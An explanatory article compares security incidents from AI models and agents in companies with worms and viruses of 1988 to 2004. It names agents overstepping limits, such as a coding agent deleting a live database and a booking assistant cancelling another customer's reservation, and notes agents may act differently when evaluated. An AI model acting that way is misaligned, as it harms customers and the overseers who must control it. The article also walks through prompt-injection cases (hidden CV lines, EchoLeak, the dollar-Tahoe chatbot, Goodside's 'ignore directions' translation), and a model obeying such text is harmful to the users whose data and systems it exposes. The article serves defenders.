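# Security incidents from AI systems in ordinary companies: data theft, extortion and system failures, compared with early internet malware

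## What changes when a company gives an AI model access to its systems

Security incidents from AI systems are events in which a language model, or software built around one, contributes to the theft or exposure of an organization's data, to extortion, or to the failure of systems the organization depends on. A language model is a program trained on text that produces its output piece by piece and can answer the same request differently each time. These incidents have accumulated since 2022, as companies connected language models to their mail, code, databases and suppliers. Not all of them involved an attacker. They are most easily compared with the internet malware of 1988 to 2004, especially worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers without a person carrying them. How close the comparison is depends on how the newer incidents happened.

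A hypothetical wholesaler of restaurant equipment, with eighty employees, subscribes to an AI assistant. In the first week, the office manager links it to the shared mailbox for orders and complaints. Sales then adds the folder of contracts and price lists, the web developer adds the online shop's source code, and someone in customer service adds the customer database so that staff no longer have to copy addresses over. Each link takes a few minutes and has a sensible reason. Together they let one program receive mail from strangers, look up every customer and send messages outside the company, a combination that nobody at the wholesaler chose. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns businesses about assistants with access to email, files, calendars or business systems.

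### One stream of text

When a sales clerk asks the assistant what a hotel's latest email is about, the software around the model sends it a long text. The text begins with standing instructions from the assistant's owner, such as to be polite, offer only list prices and send no mail unless the user asks. The clerk's question comes next, followed by material the software has fetched, such as the hotel's email and a row from the customer database. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. Markers in the stream label each stretch as coming from the owner, the user or an outside source. The model computes a likely continuation of the whole stream.

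The labels influence that continuation but don't determine it. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on language models' internal activity to measure which role a model assigns to each piece of text, and tested them on a short conversation about gardening. They then labelled every line as coming from the user. The classifiers still scored passages phrased like the model's own reasoning at 85% for reasoning on average, and only 2% for user text. Wording had more effect than the label, and the same pattern appeared in other models.

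Giving an AI model access to company systems can go wrong without any attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email program in which the model was told never to act on requests inside emails. It was asked to summarize a message from a colleague who was planning a team event and wanted a reply with the subject "Confirm", but the model sent the reply.

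To measure the weakness, Zverev and colleagues built 9,160 test items. Each contains a small extra question, such as what a group of crows is called, which they placed once among the instructions and once inside the data that the model should only analyse. Of the questions a model answers as instructions, the score is the share it does not answer when they appear in the data, so a perfect score is 1. A model that answers 100 questions as instructions, and also answers 60 of them in the data, scores 0.4. None of the models they tested separated instructions from data well, and the usual remedies (careful prompts, extra training) either helped little or made the models less useful.

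Those models date from 2024, and newer ones resist crude attempts much better. Ye and colleagues had agents summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send off a file of secrets. When the command was plainly worded, one model carried it out in 26% of attempts and the others in at most 2%. Cleverer wording succeeded far more often. So training and labels lower the wholesaler's failure rate, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

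Prompt injection, a term security specialists have used since 2022, is text that an attacker writes and an AI system follows as if it were an instruction from its user or owner. The name recalls an older weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly built site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by marking the form's content as data, so the database engine cannot run any of it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models allow no such fix, because inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

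OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes much the same view. Fortune (2025) quoted a company post that calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A supplier has some interest in lowering expectations, but here it agrees with a government agency with no product to sell. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a little more hopeful. It counts separators and role labels as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. It lists the missing boundary as an open research problem, with proposals such as blocks of text that a model could take information from but that could not change its goals or permissions.

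### What a test in advance can establish

The wholesaler's web shop follows rules written by a programmer, and a tester can check them one by one. The assistant follows instructions in ordinary language, which leave gaps, and its output varies. Prompts that look identical can lead to different actions because the model has randomness built in, the rest of the text it processes may differ, and the systems around it change, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

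*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent that completes a task once may fail when someone runs the same task again, and that even a clearly specified task can be approached in several ways, some more reliable than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that users in a business therefore cannot predict whether a second run will produce the same result, follow the same steps or cost the same.

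A trial without failures is therefore only limited evidence that a task is safe. Suppose the wholesaler tries out a risky task 15 times and nothing goes wrong. By the statistics that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies to its own experiments, the true failure rate could still be about 20%, or about 11% after 30 clean runs. These figures apply only to the task the wholesaler tested. Customers will write emails that nobody anticipated, and the six agencies add that agents may behave differently while being evaluated.

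### From a wrong sentence to a wrong action

When a plain chatbot gives a wrong answer, it has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use and acts on the results, for example by running commands or sending email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) likewise distinguishes agents, which carry out actions over time under goals and permissions that people set, from chat systems, which only supply advice or other output.

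The model still only produces text. The surrounding software gives it tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "run this command". The model writes a tool's name and the details needed to run it. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it writes that the job is done. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, this loop ran for at most 10 to 26 turns, depending on the setting. Because each tool runs before the model continues, a mistake partway through can send an email or delete a file before the model writes its next line.

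How far the mistake reaches depends on credentials, the passwords, access tokens or keys that let a person or program into a system. The software uses the company's credentials whenever it runs a tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the model, the software around it, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The paper notes that a capable model may hold no authority and a weak one may hold broad credentials. Buying a better model does not reduce how much of the wholesaler's systems a mistake can reach if the assistant keeps its access to everything.

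Permission checks that work for staff can fail for an agent. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access to every file on every company device. A malicious insider outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to, although the insider's do not. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

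The browser agent in OpenAI's Atlas clicks and types as the user would, with the same data and context, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company concedes that this makes the agent a more valuable target for attackers.

The risk also varies with whether the credentials are for a production system, the live system that customers and staff depend on, or for a copy used for testing. The wholesaler's online shop is a production system. Emptying a database is routine on a test copy, but an agent with credentials for both can run the same command on the production system, where it would be a disaster.

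For AI systems that can use tools, David C recommends planning for the worst that could happen if the company gave an attacker those tools directly. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's level. The rule would make the wholesaler much safer, but it would also remove most of the assistant's usefulness. After opening a stranger's email, the assistant could no longer look up the customer database to answer it.

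### Three routes to harm and three outcomes

Harm can reach a company by three routes, and each has a short example.

- Steering: an attacker gets the AI system to do something for him. In David C's illustration, a job applicant hides a line in his CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve him for interview.
- Theft: an attacker takes what the AI system or its supplier holds, such as data or credentials. In a scenario of the six agencies, an intruder breaks into a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, gains the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments.
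- Error: the AI system causes harm in the course of an ordinary task, with nobody trying to misuse it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) relates that an assistant, asked to book gym classes in Australia, made reservations further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo.

Only the gym booking is a real event. The theft scenario also shows that an intruder can combine routes, because the intruder goes on to steer the purchasing agent by sending it crafted requests. The intruder's actions look legitimate because the logs record them under the agent's trusted name. The agencies point out that agents attract thieves because user prompts, company documents and the keys to connected services accumulate in one system.

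The outcomes fall into three groups. Data theft or exposure means that information reaches people who should not have it. Extortion is a demand for money backed by a threat, usually to publish stolen data or leave a system unusable. A system failure means that live records or services disappear, stop working or change without authorization.

| Route | Data theft or exposure | Extortion | System failure |
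|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A hidden line in an email makes the assistant send out the customer list | The sender threatens to publish the list | A hidden line makes the assistant cancel open orders |
| Theft | An intruder copies the contracts with a key taken from the assistant's supplier | The intruder demands money for silence | The intruder deletes the shop's database with the same key |
| Error | The assistant attaches the price agreements to the wrong email | An outsider finds the document and asks for money | The assistant empties the live database instead of the test copy |

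The link between error and extortion is the weakest, since a person has to find the exposed data and make the demand. Evidence for the other pairings is firmer. Wang and colleagues collected 76 prompt injections that researchers had demonstrated on products on the market. Of these, 44 disclosed data and 27 changed systems without authorization. Their incidents without an attacker also include both kinds of damage, such as deleted databases and internal screenshots that coding agents put on public pages under employees' accounts.

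### Realized harm and demonstrated attacks

News reports use the word "incident" both for realized harm, which a real party suffered, and for demonstrated attacks, which researchers showed to work but which have no recorded victim. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly reported events, illustrates the difference with two cases from the summer of 2025. A coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a company's live database, which the registry counts as realized harm. The registry classifies EchoLeak, a crafted email with which researchers got Microsoft's office assistant Copilot to send out internal data, as a demonstrated attack because nobody documented a harmed customer, even though Copilot was on sale and the published account described EchoLeak as a real-world exploit.

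The labels are based on the public record, so an attack is still labelled as demonstrated if its victim never noticed it or never made it public. A researcher's test can also count as realized harm. Kumar and colleagues classify one demonstration this way because the code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part. Their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose, but the distinction does not help security companies, since it keeps many alarming demonstrations out of the count of actual damage.

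Combining demonstrated attacks with real incidents gives a wrong picture of what goes wrong in companies. Of the 89 demonstrated attacks that Wang and colleagues collected, 88 involve an adversary, as expected, because security researchers look for attacks. Of their 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Someone who looked only at the demonstrations would expect hidden commands everywhere and might overlook accidents such as careless deletions. Neither set of counts shows how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many companies did not report incidents. Wang and colleagues also count only events in which an agent's own action caused the harm or served an attacker, which excludes thefts of data copied directly from an AI supplier's servers.

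Reports of real damage can give the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed source they could open and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. The sources contradicted two reports outright. One of them had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated and found human error.

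## Early internet malware, 1988 to 2004

The internet of 1988 linked about 60,000 computers, and most of its users were researchers at universities, companies and government agencies. Nobody ran it as a whole. Each site chose its own security measures, and system managers often did the job part-time alongside their own research, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. Malware, software that works against the computer's owner, already existed, but it mostly infected personal computers. Most of these programs were viruses, which, unlike worms, need a person to spread them, usually unknowingly.

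### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause trouble across the internet. (Morris II, a test worm that researchers aimed at AI email assistants in 2024, is named after it.) Programmers at several universities spent the following days turning the worm's machine code back into readable code. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) and *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describe it in detail, the latter written by members of the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The worm could infect only two types of computer, the VAX and the Sun 3, running versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's, and it had four ways of getting into them.

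The finger service gave out public information about a computer's users, such as a full name or telephone extension. It set aside a fixed amount of memory for each request and read the request with a library routine that did not check its length. The worm sent 536 bytes, more than the space could hold. The excess overwrote the address at which the program should resume, and the new address pointed back into the worm's message, which contained instructions to open a command line for the sender. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The attack worked only on VAX computers; on Sun computers the same message crashed the finger program.

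Sendmail, the program that routed and delivered mail, had a debug command for testers. With debugging on, a sender could name a program as the recipient of a message, and sendmail would run that program with the message as its input. The worm addressed its mail to the command interpreter. Several people had told Berkeley that its system shipped with debugging enabled, but the next release still had it on, as did Sun's.

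The Morris worm of 1988 could spread through trusted logins, which were a convenience feature rather than a software flaw. An administrator or user could list other computers whose users were allowed to log in without a password. Once the worm was on one machine in such a group, it could enter the others, and it also read the lists to find more targets.

The worm also guessed passwords. Unix stored them in scrambled form in a file that every user could read, so the worm could scramble a guess and compare the result without leaving a failed login in the records. It first tried an empty password, the account name, the account name doubled or reversed, and the user's names, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the system's spelling dictionary, which had 24,474 entries. Earlier research cited by Spafford suggested that the simple guesses alone could open up to 30% of accounts where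 users were careless. When a guess worked, the worm tried the password on the same person's accounts on other computers, because people often reused passwords.

Each time the worm broke into a computer, it sent over a short program, which the computer compiled and ran. That program fetched the rest of the worm, which came in a separate version for each make of machine. The new copy then deleted its files from the disk, took the name of an ordinary Unix command interpreter, and began looking for the next computer.

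Morris had included a check to limit the number of copies on each machine. A new copy looked for an existing one, and if it found one, a random draw decided which should stop. An administrator could have exploited this by running a fake copy that made every new copy quit. Spafford thought this was probably why one copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. On a machine that the worm entered 70 times, about ten copies would keep running.

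Other faults besides this rule contributed to the overload, though accounts of the worm often blame the rule alone. A copy that lost the draw worked through many of its password guesses before quitting. Copies that arrived within seconds of each other often failed to detect one another. The check also timed out on slow machines, so copies were less likely to quit on a computer that the worm had already overloaded. Spafford also found an error in the main loop that made a copy infect another computer on the local network whenever it failed to find a target further away. Some machines became too busy to do anything else, and some crashed. The worm deleted no data and almost never gained an administrator's privileges.

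Many sites disconnected from the network or shut down their mail, which also kept them from receiving advice. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning with three correct countermeasures. It sat for 20 hours on a mail relay that was down for most of the crisis, and reached MIT's main computing project on Saturday. Berkeley and MIT stayed connected throughout and exchanged findings. By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm.

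### Six thousand machines

Most retellings say that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis trace the figure to a television interview on the Thursday night after the worm's release. Two MIT officials said that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole network, and some then changed the result to "at least 6,000".

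GAO found no official count because no organization was responsible for making one, and it noted that the proportion of vulnerable machines differed at other sites. A Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the internet thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. That estimate is also uncertain, because Eichin and Rochlis quote a message from Stanford saying that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, about 2,500 of them. If the message was right, Stanford alone had more infected machines than the low end of the Harvard range.

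The cost is just as uncertain. The same Harvard researcher estimated it at $100,000 to $10 million. Two government sites reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time, for a total above his minimum.

### An emergency team and a conviction

In mid-November 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It was the first organization of its kind, with five people at the centre and more than 100 specialists on call. CERT could coordinate the response to an emergency and share information about flaws, but repairs depended on many separate parties, and it had no authority to make them act. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches (small fixes for flaws). One manufacturer told GAO that a single repair could require about 12 different patches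 and cost millions of dollars to distribute. Some system managers did not install the patches they received because they lacked time or feared new errors.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 was untested and did not define "access", and GAO doubted that it covered every such program. But in January 1990 a jury convicted Morris, the first person to stand trial under the act for releasing a worm. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove that he intended damage, but the appeals court held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that intending to enter the computers without authorization was enough.

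### Disks, documents and love letters

The first well-known case of extortion by software began in December 1989, when Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed around 20,000 floppy disks. Recipients included subscribers to a computer magazine and people who had attended an AIDS conference. The disk carried a questionnaire about the risk of infection. It also installed a program that counted the computer's restarts and, after about 90, scrambled the names of the files and hid the folders. The program then displayed a message demanding $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Nobody knows how many people paid. Because the program left the contents of the files alone and used the same key for every victim, specialists could soon publish free tools that undid the damage. British police charged Popp, but a court found him unfit to stand trial.

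By the mid-1990s, companies had learned to be careful with unknown disks and programs, but not with documents. Microsoft Word documents could contain macros, small programs that automate tasks, and Word automatically ran any macro named AutoOpen when someone opened the file. The Concept virus of 1995 used such a macro to copy itself into the template for all new documents, and from there into whatever the user next saved under a new name. Concept did no deliberate damage. The macro in which its author could have put a destructive command contained only a remark that this was enough to prove his point. The virus still spread worldwide as people exchanged documents, and Microsoft itself shipped infected files on a CD-ROM.

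Melissa was a macro virus that spread by email. David L. Smith, a programmer in New Jersey, released it in March 1999 in a document that claimed to list passwords for pornographic websites. When someone opened the document, the macro told Microsoft's mail program, Outlook, to send it to the first 50 entries in the address book. The subject line named the sender, who was someone the recipient knew. The traffic swamped mail servers, and several large companies shut theirs down. Melissa could also infect a user's own documents and mail those out, which could expose confidential files. Smith pleaded guilty and received 20 months in prison. He also accepted a damage figure of more than $80 million, which came from an agreement with prosecutors and not from an audit of losses.

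ILOVEYOU spread from the Philippines in May 2000 as a program attached to an email, rather than inside a document. The email professed love, and the attachment looked like a text file because Windows hid the end of its name, which marked it as a program. GAO's *Information Security* notes that the message typically came from someone the recipient knew, and that the worm affected only Windows and did nothing unless the recipient opened the attachment. Once opened, it sent itself to everyone in the address book, while Melissa had stopped at 50 addresses. It also overwrote pictures and other files and tried to fetch a program that stole passwords. Press reports put the damage in the billions of dollars, but such totals rest on assumed numbers of infected machines and hours of work. Philippine prosecutors dropped the case against the suspected author, Onel de Guzman, because the country had no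 law against what he was accused of doing.

### Code Red, Nimda and Slammer

Email worms needed a user to click, but Code Red, which spread in July 2001, entered computers through a service that accepted connections from the internet, as the Morris worm had. It exploited a buffer overflow in the website search component of Microsoft's web server program. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. The worm tried internet addresses at random, and on 19 July alone it infected more than 359,000 computers. It defaced some websites and then directed its copies to flood the White House's site, whose operators avoided the attack by changing the site's address. Code Red existed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it, but an unpatched computer could soon be infected again.

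Nimda followed in September 2001 and spread by several routes. It arrived as an email attachment that could run as soon as someone viewed the message in an unpatched mail program. It copied itself to shared folders, entered web servers through older flaws and backdoors left by a successor of Code Red, and added itself to the servers' pages so that visitors might download it. An administrator who closed one route could still have machines infected through another, and cleaning up meant disconnecting whole office networks. Nobody has a reliable total for infections or cost.

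The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database program SQL Server and a smaller edition of it. A patch had existed since July 2002. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports at least 75,000 infected computers and estimates that the worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second.

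At 8.5 seconds per doubling, Slammer would have doubled about 7.1 times in a minute, turning one infected computer into roughly 130. An uncertainty of one second in the doubling time means the growth could have been anywhere from about 80-fold to 256-fold. Code Red, which took 37 minutes to double, would have needed more than four hours to grow as much.

Slammer spread so fast because it was small and needed no reply from its target. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply before sending its 4 kilobytes. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which a computer could send without waiting, so only the capacity of the computer's internet link limited its speed. Moore and colleagues measured an average of about 4,000 attempts per second from each infected machine. There were about 75,000 vulnerable computers among 4.3 billion possible addresses, so about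 one attempt in 57,000 would succeed. Each infected machine would therefore find a new victim roughly every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured one.

Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone filled the links of infected sites and crashed network equipment. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre of Bellevue, Washington. The article reports that many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but protected almost no computers, because nearly all the vulnerable ones were already infected. It concludes that defences had to work automatically. The researchers never found the person who wrote the worm. Nicholas Weaver,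 one of the researchers, said in a press release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

### What reduced these attacks

In January 2002, after Code Red and Nimda, Microsoft's chairman Bill Gates sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that they must put fixing security problems ahead of adding features. The company interrupted work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and review old code. These new priorities did not help customers who kept the old settings and did not install patches. Slammer spread a year later through a product that customers already had, and in August 2003 another worm, Blaster, entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched only the month before.

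Most of the remedies therefore changed default settings. After ILOVEYOU, Microsoft made Outlook block attachments that contained programs. Windows Server 2003 no longer installed the web server by default, so a flaw in it could not expose companies that had never needed one. The largest change for ordinary computers came in August 2004, when Service Pack 2 for Windows XP turned on the firewall, which blocks uninvited connections. Windows XP had included the firewall since 2001 but left it off by default. The service pack also urged owners to accept automatic patches.

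Memory protections addressed buffer overflows directly. One kind places a secret value next to the stored address and stops the program if that value changes, as it would have during the attack on the finger service. Another prevents the memory that holds incoming data from being used for instructions, so an attacker who redirects the program into his own message crashes it instead of getting a command line. Service Pack 2 applied this second kind to the core of Windows. Windows Vista, sold to consumers from January 2007, added a third, which changes the position of programs in memory at each start so attackers can't easily predict which address to write.

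Each delay below runs from the first attack in this history that exploited the weakness to the year Microsoft made the defence a default or recommended setting in its products.

| Defence | Attack | Default or recommended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook refuses program attachments | ILOVEYOU, 2000 | 2001 | 1 |
| No web server unless someone asks for it | Code Red, 2001 | 2003 | 2 |
| Automatic patches | Code Red, 2001 | 2004 | 3 |
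| Firewall on | Morris worm, 1988 | 2004 | 16 |
| Data memory cannot run instructions | Morris worm, 1988 | 2004 | 16 |
| Word blocks macros in files from the internet | Concept, 1995 | 2022 | 27 |

Macros took longest to restrict because businesses relied on them. From 1997 Word could warn users about macros, and later versions disabled unknown ones, but users could switch them back on. From about 2014 criminals revived macro malware by sending invoices with instructions to click the button that enabled macros. Microsoft did not remove that button for files from the internet until 2022.

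The defences made large worms rarer but did not end them. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, and WannaCry spread around the world in May 2017. Both used flaws that Microsoft had already patched. The motive for writing malware had also changed, which makes it hard to say how much of the decline the defences caused. A worm that flooded every network within minutes alerted everyone and earned its author nothing. By 2003, versions of the email worm Sobig were turning infected computers into relays for spam, and criminals learned to control large numbers of machines without being noticed and rent them out. From 2007, the Zeus program stole online banking passwords.

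Extortion returned on a large scale in 2013 with CryptoLocker, which avoided both of Popp's mistakes. It encrypted files with one key, and the only key that could decrypt them stayed on the criminals' server. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung had described this scheme in 1996. Victims could pay in Bitcoin, so the criminals didn't need a post office box.

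## Chatbots in companies, 2022 to 2024: leaked secrets and false promises

The worms and viruses of 1988 to 2004 had to get into a company's computers before they could do harm there. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employees began sending company data out by copying it into the chatbot to finish their work faster. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's servers, so whatever they typed went to an outside firm that often had no contract with their employer. In February 2023, several Wall Street banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, banned or restricted it, according to a Bloomberg News article in Carrier Management (2023).

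### What Samsung's engineers pasted

Samsung Electronics also blocked ChatGPT at first. Its chip division lifted the block on 11 March 2023 and told staff not to enter private information. Less than three weeks later, the magazine Economist Korea reported three cases in which employees had done so (Jeong, 2023, *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*). One employee pasted in the complete source code of a faulty program for downloading measurement data on factory equipment and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to make it more efficient. A third recorded a meeting on a phone, transcribed it with an app from the internet company Naver, and asked ChatGPT to write minutes from the transcript.

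Samsung's leak did not involve an attack, and ChatGPT did what the employees wanted. Samsung told staff that it could not retrieve text from an external server. It limited each question to ChatGPT to 1,024 bytes, roughly a thousand characters, which is enough for a short function but not a whole program.

At the end of April Samsung went further and banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices and networks. It warned staff that they could be fired for breaking the rules. According to *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023), Samsung issued the ban to the division that makes phones and home appliances, although the three cases had occurred in the chip division. Jeong had reported in March that the phone division already did not allow ChatGPT, so the new rule mainly extended the ban to other chatbots.

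### Who saw the data

Samsung banned AI chatbots after engineers accidentally leaked source code by uploading it to ChatGPT, according to a company memo seen by Bloomberg. Samsung confirmed the ban to Bloomberg, which could not establish what the code contained. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, also reported that the chip division had found three cases of misuse. The details of those cases come from Economist Korea, and Samsung declined to confirm them to that publication.

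None of this shows that another ChatGPT user ever saw the code. Jeong wrote that secrets entered in a question could leak to an unspecified number of people, and Samsung's memo mentioned disclosure to other users as a concern. Retellings often reported that possibility as fact. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, also uses the word "leak" in the title of an AI-generated entry in its list of AI incidents, *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026). The word is accurate if it means that the data reached OpenAI without permission.

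On 14 March 2023, two weeks before the Samsung story, David C and Paul J explained in *ChatGPT and large language models*, written for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model does not automatically absorb the questions people ask it, so a secret in one conversation does not turn up in the next person's answers. But the provider can read and store the questions, and may use them in developing later versions. Samsung's code could have reached a stranger that way only if OpenAI had trained a later model on it, the model had memorized it, and someone had written a prompt that brought it out. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened. In April 2023 OpenAI added a setting that let users keep their chats out of training.

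Samsung developed its own model, Gauss, and kept its restrictions for three years. Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company opened ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its phone and appliance division. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) says the offer extends to all of Samsung's employees in Korea. The text they enter still goes to an outside company's servers, but now under a business contract with controls over users and data. OpenAI praises these controls, though it has a commercial interest in doing so.

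### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

David C and Paul J had also warned that stored questions might become public through a hack or, more likely, by accident. Six days later some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, a free software library that many programmers use.

OpenAI kept copies of user information in a faster store so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request. Its servers reached the store through a pool of reusable connections. On each connection, a program sent a request and treated the next answer to arrive as its own. If a request was cancelled after it was sent, its answer stayed on the connection and went to the next request, even if that request concerned a different user. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type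 matched and a stranger's details appeared on a page that looked normal. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server and inadvertently caused a surge of cancelled requests.

Besides the titles, users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers to ChatGPT Plus who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI did not publish how many people this was. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of credit cards, but no full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else, because a stranger would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or look at a particular account page during those hours.

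The language model did not contribute to this fault, and the same bug could have affected an online shop. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, worked with the library's maintainers to patch it, and added a check that stored data belongs to the user who requests it. The fault occurred during the weeks when Samsung's chip division was using ChatGPT, but there is no report that a stranger saw any of Samsung's text.

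### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies also put chatbots on their own websites, where they could mislead customers. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the date the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. An Air Canada employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

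Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the correct procedure and that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. It also relied on contract terms that it never submitted. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted the liability argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot simply part of Air Canada's website.

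Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88 based on the decision's own figures, but two arithmetic errors each lowered them by $10.

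Business Law Today points out that the ruling was not a court decision, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. It is unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot was more than such a tool. People often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing a policy, but the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out. The airline did say it had noted the problem so that it could correct the chatbot.

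### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, told its ChatGPT-based chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an expensive car, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. No sale followed, so there was no direct loss. The dealer took the chatbot down after screenshots spread online. The visitor would have had trouble with the test that Rivers applied in Canada, because he had dictated the promise himself, whereas Moffatt had believed the chatbot.

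In September 2022 pranksters embarrassed remoteli.io, a recruitment start-up whose Twitter bot used OpenAI's model GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They found they could give the bot commands in their posts. One user got it to reveal its standing instructions, which told it to respond to tweets with a positive attitude towards remote work. Another got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

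### How prompt injection got its name

The remoteli.io pranks came days after the weakness was named prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) credits the discovery to Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore its directions and print a taunt, which it did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain such tricks, but the model still printed the taunt.

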